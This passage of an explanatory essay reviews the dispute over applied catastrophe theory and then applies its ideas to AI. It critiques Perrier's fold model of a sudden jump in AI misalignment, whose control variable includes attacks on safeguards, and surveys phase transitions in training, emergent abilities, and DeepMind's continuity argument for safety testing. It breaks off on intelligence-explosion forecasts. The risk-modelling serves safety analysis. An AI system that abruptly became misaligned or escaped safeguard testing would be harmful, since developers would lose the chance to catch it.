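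The experiments were also short, rarely lasting more than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. Sediments preserve much longer records, and the introduction to a 2021 *Special feature* on such data reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised after their environment changed. These records show that large shifts happen, but a shift can follow a large change in climate without any threshold.

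Hillebrand and several Stockholm researchers later wrote about the dispute in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022). They accept that some ecosystems switch abruptly, such as shallow lakes that turn from clear to murky. They distinguish between the number of cases that support a theory, n, and the proportion p = n/N, where N is the number of all relevant cases. Researchers usually begin work on a new theory by looking for examples, which increases n. To estimate p, ecologists also have to count the lakes that changed gradually, and journals are less likely to publish studies of those lakes.

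## The general case against applied catastrophe theory, and the replies

The mathematicians who attacked catastrophe theory in the 1970s questioned whether Thom's theorem gave anyone a reason to expect a fold or a cusp outside physics. This was a more basic doubt than the ecologists' dispute over how many ecosystems have thresholds. The mathematicians criticised Zeeman's models individually and also objected to the method as a whole. Some of their general objections apply even to a model with good data.

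### How the dispute unfolded

The first doubts came from inside the field. John Guckenheimer, an American mathematician who worked on dynamical systems, reviewed Thom's book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1973. That same year, according to Rosser, he emphasised that the theory does not allow time to be a control variable. But he later wrote to *Nature* in support of the theory, and Rosser counts his 1978 article on the controversy among the more balanced accounts.

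Hector Sussmann, of Rutgers University, also knew the mathematics well. In 1975 he published a 42-page article on catastrophe theory in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. His 1976 paper turned to the applications. As a follower of Popper, he left out Thom's own applied work except for one illustration, so the dispute was mostly about Zeeman from the start.

In February 1977 a long critique by Sussmann and Raphael Zahler began to circulate as a preprint. In April the journalist Gina Kolata, who had interviewed many experts, published "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes" in *Science*. *Science* printed letters in response, including one each from Deakin and Sussmann. In October Zahler and Sussmann published a five-page attack in *Nature*. Zeeman, Thom, Stewart, Berry and several others replied in letters, and Zahler answered them early in 1978.

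In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978), Tim Poston wrote that these letters had pointed out "many errors, misquotations etc." in the *Nature* article, and that Zahler's answer contained new ones. Poston had written a textbook on the theory with Stewart, so he was hardly neutral. One of his specific complaints concerned the work of J. J. Kozak and C. J. Benham, who had used the theory to model how proteins lose their folded shape. According to Poston, Zahler and Sussmann criticised Kozak and Benham's first paper without knowing of two sequels, which had already dealt with every objection that didn't depend on misrepresentation.

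The long critique, *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978), filled 100 pages in *Synthese* the year after Kolata's article. In *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, Szpiro (2006) calls it "devastating" and reports its conclusion that the theory was legitimate only in physics and engineering. Its use for buckling columns and caustics was therefore never seriously in dispute.

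In November 1978 the *Bulletin* published Smale's nine-page review of Zeeman's collected papers (Smale 1978). Smale judged that catastrophe theory had limited substance and that its promoters had given mathematicians and the public a false picture of its power. His criticism was especially damaging because he had won the Fields Medal for his work in topology, had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s, and had encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory.

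Rosser considers some of the other criticisms petty in retrospect, such as the complaint that important papers had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings. In 1979 a satire of Sussmann and Zahler's work appeared under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

### Systems without a potential

Thom's theorem covers systems that move downhill on a potential, and many systems do not. Suppose a system has two state variables, x and y, which change at the rates f and g. In the simplest setting, a potential exists only if

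∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x

so x must respond to y exactly as y responds to x. Foxes and rabbits fail this test, because more rabbits lead to more foxes while more foxes lead to fewer rabbits.

The usual reply is that a Lyapunov function may be enough. Take the equations

dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = −x − y

Here x responds to y with a coefficient of 1, and y responds to x with a coefficient of −1, so there is no potential. But the quantity L = x² + y² changes at the rate

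2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²)

which is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The system spirals inwards, and L keeps falling until it gets there, much as energy would. Without the terms −x in the first equation and −y in the second, the system would circle for ever. No Lyapunov function could then exist, because a quantity that always falls can't return to its starting value after each lap.

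Thom himself conceded in interviews that catastrophe theory does not even describe a thrown object, which has kinetic as well as potential energy. Applying the theory strictly requires assuming something like infinite friction, so that nothing moves unless a force is pushing it. This matters less than it seems to for an object that eventually comes to rest, because ordinary friction lowers its total energy until it stops, so the total energy can serve as the Lyapunov function.

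A further reply comes from bifurcation theory, the general study of how a system's behaviour changes with its control variables. When a stable state is about to vanish by meeting an unstable one, the system usually recovers slowly in one direction and quickly in all the others. Its slow motion then follows an equation with a single variable, and such an equation always has a potential, as the budworm equation does. This reply does not apply when a stable state gives way to an oscillation, but it covers most of the jumps Zeeman had in mind.

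The objection therefore doesn't rule out applications in general, but it does hold against models without equations, because without equations no one can show that a model has a Lyapunov function or a single sluggish direction. Yves Balasko, an economist who had used the theory himself, eventually sided with the critics because economic models rarely have a potential. Rosser calls this a strong argument, although he lists a few economic models that do have one, including Balasko's own and some models of regional trade.

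### Time as a control variable

In Thom's theorem, a control variable is a quantity that one could hold constant while the system settles. Nobody can hold time constant. To see how much this matters, take the cusp with b = 3 and let a rise steadily at a rate r:

dx/dt = a + 3x − x³, with a = rt

The lower state still vanishes at a = 2, but the system takes time to leave it, and a keeps rising meanwhile. For small r, the jump occurs when a is about 1.6r^(2/3) above 2. It occurs at a = 2.02 if r is 0.001, at 2.08 if r is 0.01, and at roughly 2.3 if r is 0.1. The theorem's answer is a good approximation only if the control changes slowly enough.

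In 1983 Thom replied that the catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time, as long as that system is transversal to the catastrophe set. Roughly, the system's path must cut cleanly across the edges of the cusp, not just touch them or run along them. Rosser accepts the argument but thinks it would be very difficult to show that a real system meets this condition. In his view, a model that uses time explicitly as an independent variable is not really a catastrophe model.

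This difficulty affects Thom's account of embryos more than Zeeman's models, because quantities such as fear or the cost of war can in principle stay constant. The approximation may still be good for an embryo if each cell's chemistry settles much faster than the signals around it change. A biologist has to measure both speeds to find out.

### Seven forms among many

The critics also pointed out that Thom's seven catastrophes are only a small part of all possible jumps. An aircraft wing that suddenly starts to flutter is an example. Let A be the amplitude of the flutter and μ a control variable that increases with airspeed, and suppose that

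dA/dt = μA + A³ − A⁵

While μ is negative, the wing can stay still. When μ passes zero, the slightest disturbance makes the flutter grow until its amplitude is 1. If the pilot then slows down, the flutter continues until μ falls to −0.25, where its amplitude drops abruptly from 0.71 to zero. The wing shows four of Zeeman's five signs of a cusp: two possible outcomes for every μ between −0.25 and 0, sudden changes in both directions, hysteresis, and a range of amplitudes at which it never stays. But a fluttering wing never settles in one position, so it is not at the minimum of any potential, and the theorem does not apply.

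Stewart agreed that the theorem does not classify all sudden changes, and blamed the belief that it does on misunderstandings of popular accounts. Readers had some excuse, since Zeeman himself had made nearly the same claim in *Scientific American*. Rosser thinks the objection has "rather outlived its day", because hardly anyone now believes that the theory explains everything. The objection still defeats any argument that infers a cusp from a jump alone, but it doesn't affect an engineer who has already calculated the potential.

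Thom remembered a related objection from people who studied systems derived directly from physical laws. The theorem assumes a generic system, but a law of nature may produce one that is not generic. Thom said they lectured him that he had to accept the universe as it is. Mathematicians answered part of this objection by extending the theory. Stewart's 1983 chart includes versions for systems with symmetries and for systems whose variables cannot go beyond a fixed boundary.

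### Far from the cusp point

Because the theorem is local, it can't justify the whole of the pleated surface that Zeeman drew for dogs, prisons and governments. Compare the standard cusp with a potential that has one more term:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 − x⁶/60

Near x = 0 the extra term is tiny, so the theorem classifies both potentials as cusps. When a = 0, their stable states are as follows.

| b | standard cusp | with the extra term |
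|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.32 | ±0.32 |
| 1 | ±1.00 | ±1.06 |
| 2 | ±1.41 | ±1.66 |
| 3 | ±1.73 | none |

A researcher who had data only for b up to 1 could hardly distinguish the two systems. At b = 3, however, the standard cusp has two stable states, while the other system has none and its x keeps growing. A forecast based on the standard cusp would wrongly predict that this other system settles.

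Nobody had a general reply to this objection, and Stewart listed making the local theories global first among important unsolved mathematical problems. The objection applies to every application that relies on the theorem for the shape of the surface far from the cusp point. An application can avoid it only by getting that shape from another source. For example, mechanics gives an exact formula for the column's breaking load that holds at any lean. An experimenter can also measure the response over the whole range of interest.

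### Whether a good fit means anything

Sussmann and Zahler went further and argued that some surface can be fitted to any set of points, so a local estimate can never verify a global form. A curve with 52 adjustable constants can indeed pass through any 52 weekly readings from a prison, so a perfect fit would be no evidence for the curve.

Rosser replied that this argument would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear model in economics. Some people do reject all such statistics, but their objection is not specific to catastrophe theory. A particular cusp model can also fail. With two predictors, it has about eight constants, too few to fit 52 arbitrary points exactly, and researchers can compare it with rival models or test it on data not used to fit it.

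Cobb's probability density, which made such comparisons possible, came out in the same 1978 issue of *Behavioral Science* as Sussmann and Zahler's shorter critique. Rosser finds it striking that few of the critics who called the theory untestable seem to have known of Cobb's work.

The objection was therefore wrong as a general principle, but it did apply to many of the models that existed in 1977, for which no such comparisons had been made. Rosser himself thinks that most of the criticism of the Gartree study was valid.

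### What the theorem adds to an observed jump

The most damaging objection to the behavioural models was that the mathematics added nothing to them. Sussmann and Zahler argued that the modeller observes a jump, assumes a surface with a jump in it, and then presents the surface as an explanation.

Thom said that once a researcher has the equations, as for the nerve impulse, the catastrophe model is no longer needed. If that is so, the theory could be needed only where the equations are unknown, and by the argument above it is unsupported in those cases.

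The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Berry knew the equations for light but still needed Thom's list to work out which standard wave patterns to expect. Engineers knew the equations for columns and used the theorem to confirm that they had not overlooked another kind of flaw. The theorem is useful in such cases because its conditions are known to hold.

Stewart replied to the second half by observing that most "nonlinear" methods in social science are linear after a change of variable. If y is any function of x, a researcher can define a new variable X = f(x), and the relationship becomes the straight line y = X. This is impossible when the same x can go with two different values of y. Catastrophe theory provides simple shapes for those relationships. A cusp can also predict something beyond the jump, as Zeeman's did for territorial fish.

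That is a good reason to try a cusp model, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct. Stewart suggested that a catastrophe model might help social scientists decide which variables to measure, but admitted that as of 1983 he knew of "no strong examples" of this.

The complaint is therefore unfair to the physical applications and to the few behavioural models that made a risky prediction. It is correct about the war and anorexia models, because nearly all of their conclusions were already contained in their assumptions.

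### Thom's concession

The dispute divided the theory's two founders. By 1983 Thom had come to agree with Zeeman's critics on the main point, writing that the criticism of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy" had been "in essence well founded". In later interviews, he called the practical rewards "meager" and said the theory had not led to new techniques for solving problems in any specific field. In a textbook foreword, he wrote that mathematicians could see it as part of singularity theory or as "a dubious methodology".

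He gave up less than these remarks suggest, because he had never thought the theory was mainly for practical use. He rejected what he called the critics' "neo-positive epistemology" and held that the theory's purpose was to understand reality and classify similar situations. When scientists complained that it produced only analogies, he answered that this was its proper aim. According to a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he thought it was probably the first coherent theory of analogy since Aristotle's logic.

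Thom illustrated the difference between understanding and acting with a man who climbs onto his roof to watch a flood. The man understands what is happening but can do nothing about it. Aspirin was his example of the reverse, a medicine that worked although the reasoning that led to it was absurd. He said, without vouching for the story, that people tried willow for rheumatism because willows thrive in wet places and damp weather makes rheumatism worse.

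The flood is a fair example of understanding without control, but it doesn't support the looser models. The man on the roof will find out he is wrong about the flood if the water starts to fall when he expected it to rise. Describing both an angry dog and a stock market with a cusp adds to understanding only if both have one. Thom thought that experiments are useful only when a theory is precise enough to make predictions, and that everyday experience supported most of his work. But everyday experience seldom distinguishes a cusp from a steep curve or from a mixture of two types of individual.

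Thom kept working in this direction. Wildgen writes that Thom presented a book on "semiophysics", his attempt to extend these ideas to meaning and language, at a 1988 conference in his honour. A 1994 congress in Paris discussed his work in philosophy, psychology, biology and linguistics.

### Mysticism or a philosophy of nature

Vladimir Arnold, who had extended Thom's list of forms, respected the mathematics but had little patience with Thom's philosophy. Thom had written in 1975 that the theory favours a view of the world as a "continual theatre of the battle between 'logoi'", or archetypes. Rosser reports that such remarks led Arnold to refer to the "mysticism" of catastrophe theory. Arnold also pointed out that the theory had precedents. He traced the first clear account of a stable cusp to Christiaan Huygens's work on light in 1654, and listed later contributions by William Rowan Hamilton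 and several nineteenth-century geometers, all before Henri Poincaré founded bifurcation theory in the 1880s.

In *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (1993), the philosopher Alain Boutot takes nearly the opposite view. He accepts that the practical results are limited, but argues that we should also judge the theory by what it implies about knowledge. He considers it a real revolution, the beginning of a science concerned more with understanding reality than with acting on it, and calls it "the modern philosophy of Nature".

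This defence protects the theory from the charge that it is useless, but if results no longer count, it is hard to say what would show that a particular catastrophe model is mistaken. Zeeman had promised models that experiments could test, and had asked readers to judge the method by its results. The critics mainly asked whether the models were true, and a model can be false even if nobody wants to use it.

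### What became of the mathematics and the applications

The mathematics continued to develop. By 1983 Stewart regarded the elementary theory, the part with the seven forms, as essentially complete, and counted some twenty variations developed from it within a decade. That year the American Mathematical Society published two volumes from a conference on singularities, the points at which a smooth function or map behaves exceptionally. In the English edition of their textbook, Arnold, Varchenko and Gusein-Zade described singularity theory as "still in the state of very rapid development". Mathematicians now mostly call the field singularity theory, and catastrophe theory is one part of it.

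The applications declined, though probably less abruptly than people remember. Szpiro writes that the theory vanished from the scholarly literature as suddenly as the catastrophes it was meant to analyse, but publications from those years suggest a slower decline. In 1979 a report from the US Navy's personnel research centre concluded that it was "far too early to dismiss the theory", and in 1980 Zeeman was still proposing new models, including models of job satisfaction and endangered institutions. Rosser mentions about two dozen applications in economics and neighbouring fields. More than half appeared after 1978, nearly all of those by 1987. Because his list is a selection, it shows only that work continued for years after the attacks.

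Rosser reports that by 2003 hardly any article in a leading economics journal had referred to catastrophe theory in the previous ten years, and that no ambitious young economist would dare to cite it except in ridicule or in a remote footnote. The theory kept a better reputation in psychology, in urban and ecological economics, and in France. He speculates that the French may have been more tolerant partly because they use the word *catastrophe* even for a minor social blunder.

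It is harder to say how much the critics contributed to the decline, because chaos theory and models with many interacting agents became popular in the same years. These gave researchers other ways to model sudden changes, usually without requiring a potential function.

Rosser compares the episode to a stock market bubble. The theory had been overrated, so some loss of reputation was justified, but its reputation then fell too far. His evidence is that mathematicians were never as excited about the theory as other people and never came to despise it as much. He had published catastrophe models himself, so he had an interest in the revival he recommended, but he claims only that the theory is the best tool for comparing the forms of different jumps in a system that has a potential and few variables. An economist who only wants to model a sudden change can often use methods with weaker assumptions.

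Some researchers went on using the ideas without the name. Rosser gives the example of a 2003 paper by Florian Wagener on how to manage a polluted lake. The paper never mentions catastrophe theory, but it shows that a certain kind of cusp, which Thom had described in his book, guarantees that there is a point separating the starting conditions that lead to one long-run outcome from those that lead to another.

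## Sudden jumps in AI systems: an assumed fold and a derived transition

Catastrophe theory still appears under its own name in at least one field, the study of AI risk. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (March 2025) cites Zeeman's *Scientific American* article and uses a fold to model how an AI system might suddenly become disastrous. Perrier assumes the fold, much as Zeeman did with the dog. Singular learning theory, another theory of sudden change in AI, derives its potential from the system and its training data, which is closer to how the engineers treated the column.

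### Perrier's fold

The state variable x is some measurable attribute of an AI system, such as its misalignment, meaning how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Perrier leaves open the choice of control variable α, which could be the computing power or data used in training, the system's power or independence, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards.

When α is below a critical value α_c, the system rests in a safe state near x = 0. Above it, that state disappears and x jumps to a much larger value. The loss Y, the harm that results, is zero below the threshold and g(x) above it, where g is a rising function such as x². Because α fluctuates at random, the system has some chance of crossing the threshold.

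Perrier's theorem concerns very large losses. For large y, it states that

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Someone who wanted to know the probability of an extreme loss would then only need to estimate the probability of crossing the threshold. The theorem adds that losses can have a "heavy tail", in which rare extreme events account for much of the total harm.

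Perrier fairly calls this a toy model. It uses no data, and Perrier notes how little data on AI risk exists. But the model leaves unclear what α is and how to measure it, as the first budworm model did with its foliage variable F, so a developer can't keep α below α_c.

### Checking the algebra

The mathematics also has errors, which remain in the latest version, dated 26 March 2025 in Perrier's online record. The working example is the potential

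V(x) = x³ − αx

with its threshold at α = 0. Like the standard fold potential, it has no minimum when α is negative, so the safe state that Perrier assumes below the threshold does not exist. When α is positive, the minimum is at x = √(α/3):

| α | stable state |
|---|---|
| −1 | none |
| 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 |

As α rises through zero, a stable state appears at x = 0 and grows gradually, so nothing jumps. A fold causes a jump when the parameter moves in the opposite direction and the stable state disappears.

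Changing the sign of α would solve half of this problem. The potential x³ + αx has a stable state when α is negative and loses it when α reaches zero, but a fold has no other stable state for the system to jump to. A cusp has one, at a finite distance. For example, if b is 3 and the loss is x², the loss is 4 just after the jump at a = 2 and exceeds 9 only when a exceeds 18. The chance of a loss above 9 could therefore be far smaller than the chance of a jump.

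The offset η(y) has a separate problem. If it shrinks to zero, the probability of a loss above y approaches the probability of crossing the threshold, however large y is. A 10% chance of crossing would then mean a 10% chance of an infinite loss. Perrier gets this result by assuming that x becomes infinite as α approaches the threshold from above.

Later in the proof, however, the stable state follows a power law, (α − α_c)^m, with m = ½ for the fold. If g(x) is x^p, the offset is then proportional to y^(1/(mp)), which grows with y. In the working example with a loss of x², the loss exceeds y only if α exceeds 3y. Suppose that α follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and has a 10% chance of being above zero. The probability of a loss above 1 is then only about 1 in 100,000, and using the 10% chance of crossing instead would overstate it by a factor of about 10,000.

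Perrier also mentions a stable state proportional to (α − α_c)^(−m), which becomes infinite at the threshold, though neither the fold nor the cusp has such a state. A loss above y would then occur only when α is less than η(y) above the threshold, the reverse of the theorem's inequality. The probability of such a loss would fall roughly as y^(−1/(mp)), a heavy tail. With the growing offset, a power-law tail in the loss requires a power-law tail in α, which the modeller must assume.

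One result still holds. The probability of a large loss can't exceed the probability of crossing the threshold, because Perrier defined the loss as zero below it. The practical advice to look for critical parameters and monitor them is reasonable and doesn't depend on the algebra, but the paper gives no evidence that such a parameter exists.

### A potential derived from the data

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from an explicit model. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its loss L, which is unrelated to Perrier's Y, measures how badly it predicts examples. Many different parameter settings can give the same predictions, so the best settings often form a curve or surface instead of a single point.

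The learning coefficient λ of such a solution measures how quickly the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε gets smaller. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives this volume as roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the excess loss is w², the good settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the data pin down each of d parameters separately, λ is d/2. But if the excess loss is a²b², the best settings form two crossing lines, and λ is still ½ although there are two parameters. A low λ means that many settings are almost as good as the best, so the solution is simple in the sense that fewer parameters need exact values.

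The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which keeps every possible setting in play and gives each a weight according to how well it predicts the data. After n examples, a setting with an excess loss of K has its weight reduced by a factor of e^(−nK). Only settings with an excess loss below about 1/n still count for much, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The total weight of all the settings around a solution is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

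F = nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and smaller terms are left out. The solution with the lowest free energy has the most weight. The term nL is lower for solutions that fit well, while λ log n is lower for simple ones. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple solution can have the most weight when data are scarce, and a more accurate one can overtake it as data increase.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 5 higher. Their free energies are equal when

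0.01n = 5 log n

which gives n near 4,170. If these are the only two solutions, the weights change as follows.

| examples, n | gain from better fit, 0.01n | cost of complexity, 5 log n | weight on the complex solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 0.004% |
| 3,920 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 10% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50% |
| 4,420 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.9% |

The preferred solution switches within a few hundred examples, although n grows steadily. The two solutions are minima that change rank at the switch, as under the Maxwell rule. Neither appears or vanishes, so this is not a fold, and the theory predicts no hysteresis.

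The two gaps in the worked case are invented, but for a real network L and λ are defined without reference to the jump. A researcher can calculate them first and then check whether the switch happens at the point the formula gives.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) makes this check on a very small network. The network receives six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, compresses them into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. It can represent an input as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth input is left out. In another, the tips of all six form a hexagon.

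The network is simple enough to allow exact calculations. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because three more parameters need exact values, and each adds ½. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term of 2.75, because the starting weights favoured small parameters and the hexagon's are larger. The free energies are then equal when

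0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The solution is n = 601. Without the constant, it would be about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled parameter settings at random according to their Bayesian weights, using ten data sets for each value of n. The samples changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Chen and colleagues had calculated the losses and learning coefficients without using this observed switch. This success is limited to large enough n, because below about 400 examples the sampled shapes became hard to classify and the free energy formula, an approximation for large n, is less trustworthy.

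### Why actual training may not switch

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one setting and repeatedly changes it a little to reduce the loss on a few examples. It does not weigh every possible setting. The data set usually stays the same during training, so n is fixed while the number of steps increases. The free energy formula has no term for the number of steps.

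Chen and colleagues trained the same small network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and their estimate of λ rose at each drop. The level periods matched the polygons that the theory identifies. But no run switched from pentagon to hexagon, the transition they had confirmed for Bayesian learning, even though 1,000 examples are more than enough for the hexagon to have the lower free energy. They suggest that a barrier of high loss may separate the two, or that the switch is rare. SGD training is closer to the delay rule, since a network can stay in a solution long after a better one is available.

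They therefore proposed a weaker connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". It holds that whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, the Bayesian weights also switch between those two at some value of n. The reverse need not be true. Most of the jumps they saw fitted this hypothesis, but two were between solutions for which the calculation was too sensitive to be conclusive.

Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD as only conjectural.

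One way to narrow the gap is to calculate how long training stays in a solution. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, extended the approximation by Kramers that gives the waiting time in a cusp with random disturbances. They considered two separate, equally good solutions with a barrier of height h between them, and descent with random noise of strength ε. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the average time before the system crosses from one solution to the other is

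ε^(λ − d/2) × e^(h/ε)

where λ belongs to the solution it starts from. If ε is 0.01, raising the barrier from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the wait about 22,000 times longer. Lowering λ by 1 makes it 100 times longer if everything else stays the same. So a simple solution can hold training for longer, even when the alternative is equally good and the barrier is no higher.

Wang and Zhu prove this for an idealised form of training, in which the noise is equally strong at all parameter values and in every direction. The noise in SGD changes with the parameters, and they leave the extension to SGD for later work. They also note that two separate solutions can behave identically, because different parameter settings can represent the same model.

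In an earlier experiment, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether a simpler rule held, with the change in free energy predicting the time to "grokking". A network groks when it has memorised its training examples and suddenly starts to get new ones right. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 53, 168 grokked. The waiting times varied with free energy in the expected direction, but the relation explained little of the variation. In 60 runs of the polygon network, even the direction of the relation depended on how the analysis identified a jump.

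Neither result is strong evidence against the theory. In Wang and Zhu's formula, the wait depends mainly on the barrier, and Lakkapragada compared the two end states without measuring what lay between them.

### Tests on language models

Language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, are far too large for anyone to calculate λ exactly. Researchers estimate it by slightly changing the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises.

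Estimates of λ help to divide the training of small language models into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had found. The model first learns common pairs of word fragments and then longer patterns. Next, it begins to form components that look back at the preceding fragment, and then "induction heads", which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The estimates also showed a fifth stage, but nobody had determined what mainly changed in the model during it.

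In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun reported a larger test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 published snapshots of its training. They gave it strings of nested brackets and asked which closing bracket came next. By switching off or altering parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 components that do this work. They then measured separately how tightly the model's predictions constrain each component's parameters.

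The two approaches only partly agreed. In the fully trained model, components with higher estimates of λ tended to be those whose removal mattered most, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Between successive snapshots, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component's parameters tracked changes in that component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But pairing each component with the median trend of the whole model gave 0.50, so most of this agreement reflects changes that the components share.

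Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the usual way of estimating λ. It moves each parameter by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the immediate surroundings of the trained solution. When they used disturbances small enough to preserve the predictions, the number of constrained directions kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive, because the model has no clear division between parameters that matter and those that don't. The free energy formula requires a definite λ for each solution, and nobody yet has a reliable one for a model of this size.

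Pythia-1B was also a poor candidate for a sudden switch, because it improved gradually at bracket matching and ended at 59.5% accuracy. Ji and colleagues were testing whether geometry and mechanism agree, not trying to predict when a jump would happen. No one has yet made a prediction like the one for the pentagon for a large language model.

### Have abilities jumped?

The evidence for jumps in what models can do comes mostly from comparing models of different sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute by explaining that scores that count only a perfect answer can jump while the underlying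 probabilities improve smoothly.

Suppose an answer has ten parts and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each part right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds on 0.1% of questions. At 80% per part it succeeds on 11%, and at 95% on 60%. A graph of perfect answers would make the ability seem to appear from nowhere, but it is only a steep curve, like the one for the dog.

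Scoring may not explain every sudden jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during the training of miniature models. Researchers can take many more measurements during training than by comparing a handful of finished models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) found results consistent with a transition in tasks that require combining several facts, but tested too few models to tell whether one occurred.

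The word "emergence" has added to the confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some studies use it for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. Such an ability may be surprising, but it is not evidence of a threshold.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

The most careful argument that large jumps are unlikely comes from Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. The plans rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If it does, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next.

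The assumption does not limit how fast ability grows from year to year, since research effort could accelerate if AI systems did the research. It also allows for some surprises, if they are not too large, frequent or general. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at one step of a dangerous plan might still fail at the others.

Shah and colleagues first looked at technology in general. An earlier search had found several inventions that advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of previous progress at once, but such jumps were rare. When thousands of people work on many parts of a problem and one part has a breakthrough, the other parts usually still limit overall progress.

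One study predicted AI models' scores on broad tests for models with ten times more computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. A third found a common factor behind scores on eight standard tests, and this factor rose smoothly as computing power increased 100,000-fold.

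Averages are weak evidence against jumps in single abilities, for the same reason that pooled data can hide thresholds in individual ecosystems. If 100 tasks each went from complete failure to complete success at a different model size, the average would rise by one point at a time. So Shah and colleagues also searched for jumps on single tasks. They found many, but most were smaller than 50 points, and only a few went from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made one of these on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made another on a task that researchers had picked because models did unusually badly on it. In both cases the newer model had used about ten times more computing power, so a model of intermediate size might have scored in between.

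They accepted much of the argument about scoring but saw two limits to it. Users usually care whether a program works, not how many of its characters are correct, and a smooth score is less useful as a warning if researchers choose it only after they have seen the jump. Another risk is that someone outside the company could discover a better way of using a finished model and suddenly give every user abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

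The evidence covers models up to about GPT-4 and supports continuity in their general ability. Later models could follow a different pattern. Shah and colleagues found arguments about threshold effects the most compelling ones for expecting a large jump in future. For example, a model might gain many abilities at once when it becomes able to reason coherently for long enough.

They nevertheless expected the effect to be small, partly because of an existing example. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helps only if the model is large enough, and the threshold is the size at which this method starts to score higher than direct answering. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 5 points to a model's score with direct answers and 15 points with written reasoning. If direct answers start 20 points ahead, the two methods tie after two tenfold increases. A user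 who always picks the better method sees faster progress from then on, but no jump in the score.

The free energy of the best solution behaves in the same way. Only its slope changes at the switch, even though the preferred solution changes completely. A score that changes smoothly therefore does not guarantee that a model still works as it did before. As Levine notes, two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

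Long tasks are a harder case for continuity, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets 95% of steps right will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Many long tasks could therefore become possible within a short range of model sizes, even though no stable state vanishes and the error rate may fall smoothly. Developers could predict this if they measured the error rate per step and knew how many steps the dangerous tasks require and how often a model notices and corrects its own mistakes.

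## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion: when one exponent decides the outcome

Google DeepMind's case for continuity set no limit on how fast AI could improve once AI systems did AI research themselves. Better AI would speed up the research, which would produce better AI sooner. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version is called an intelligence explosion. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect the loop to lead to a "fast takeoff", according to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay by a sceptic (Naam, 2026). In the simplest models, a single exponent determines whether that happens.

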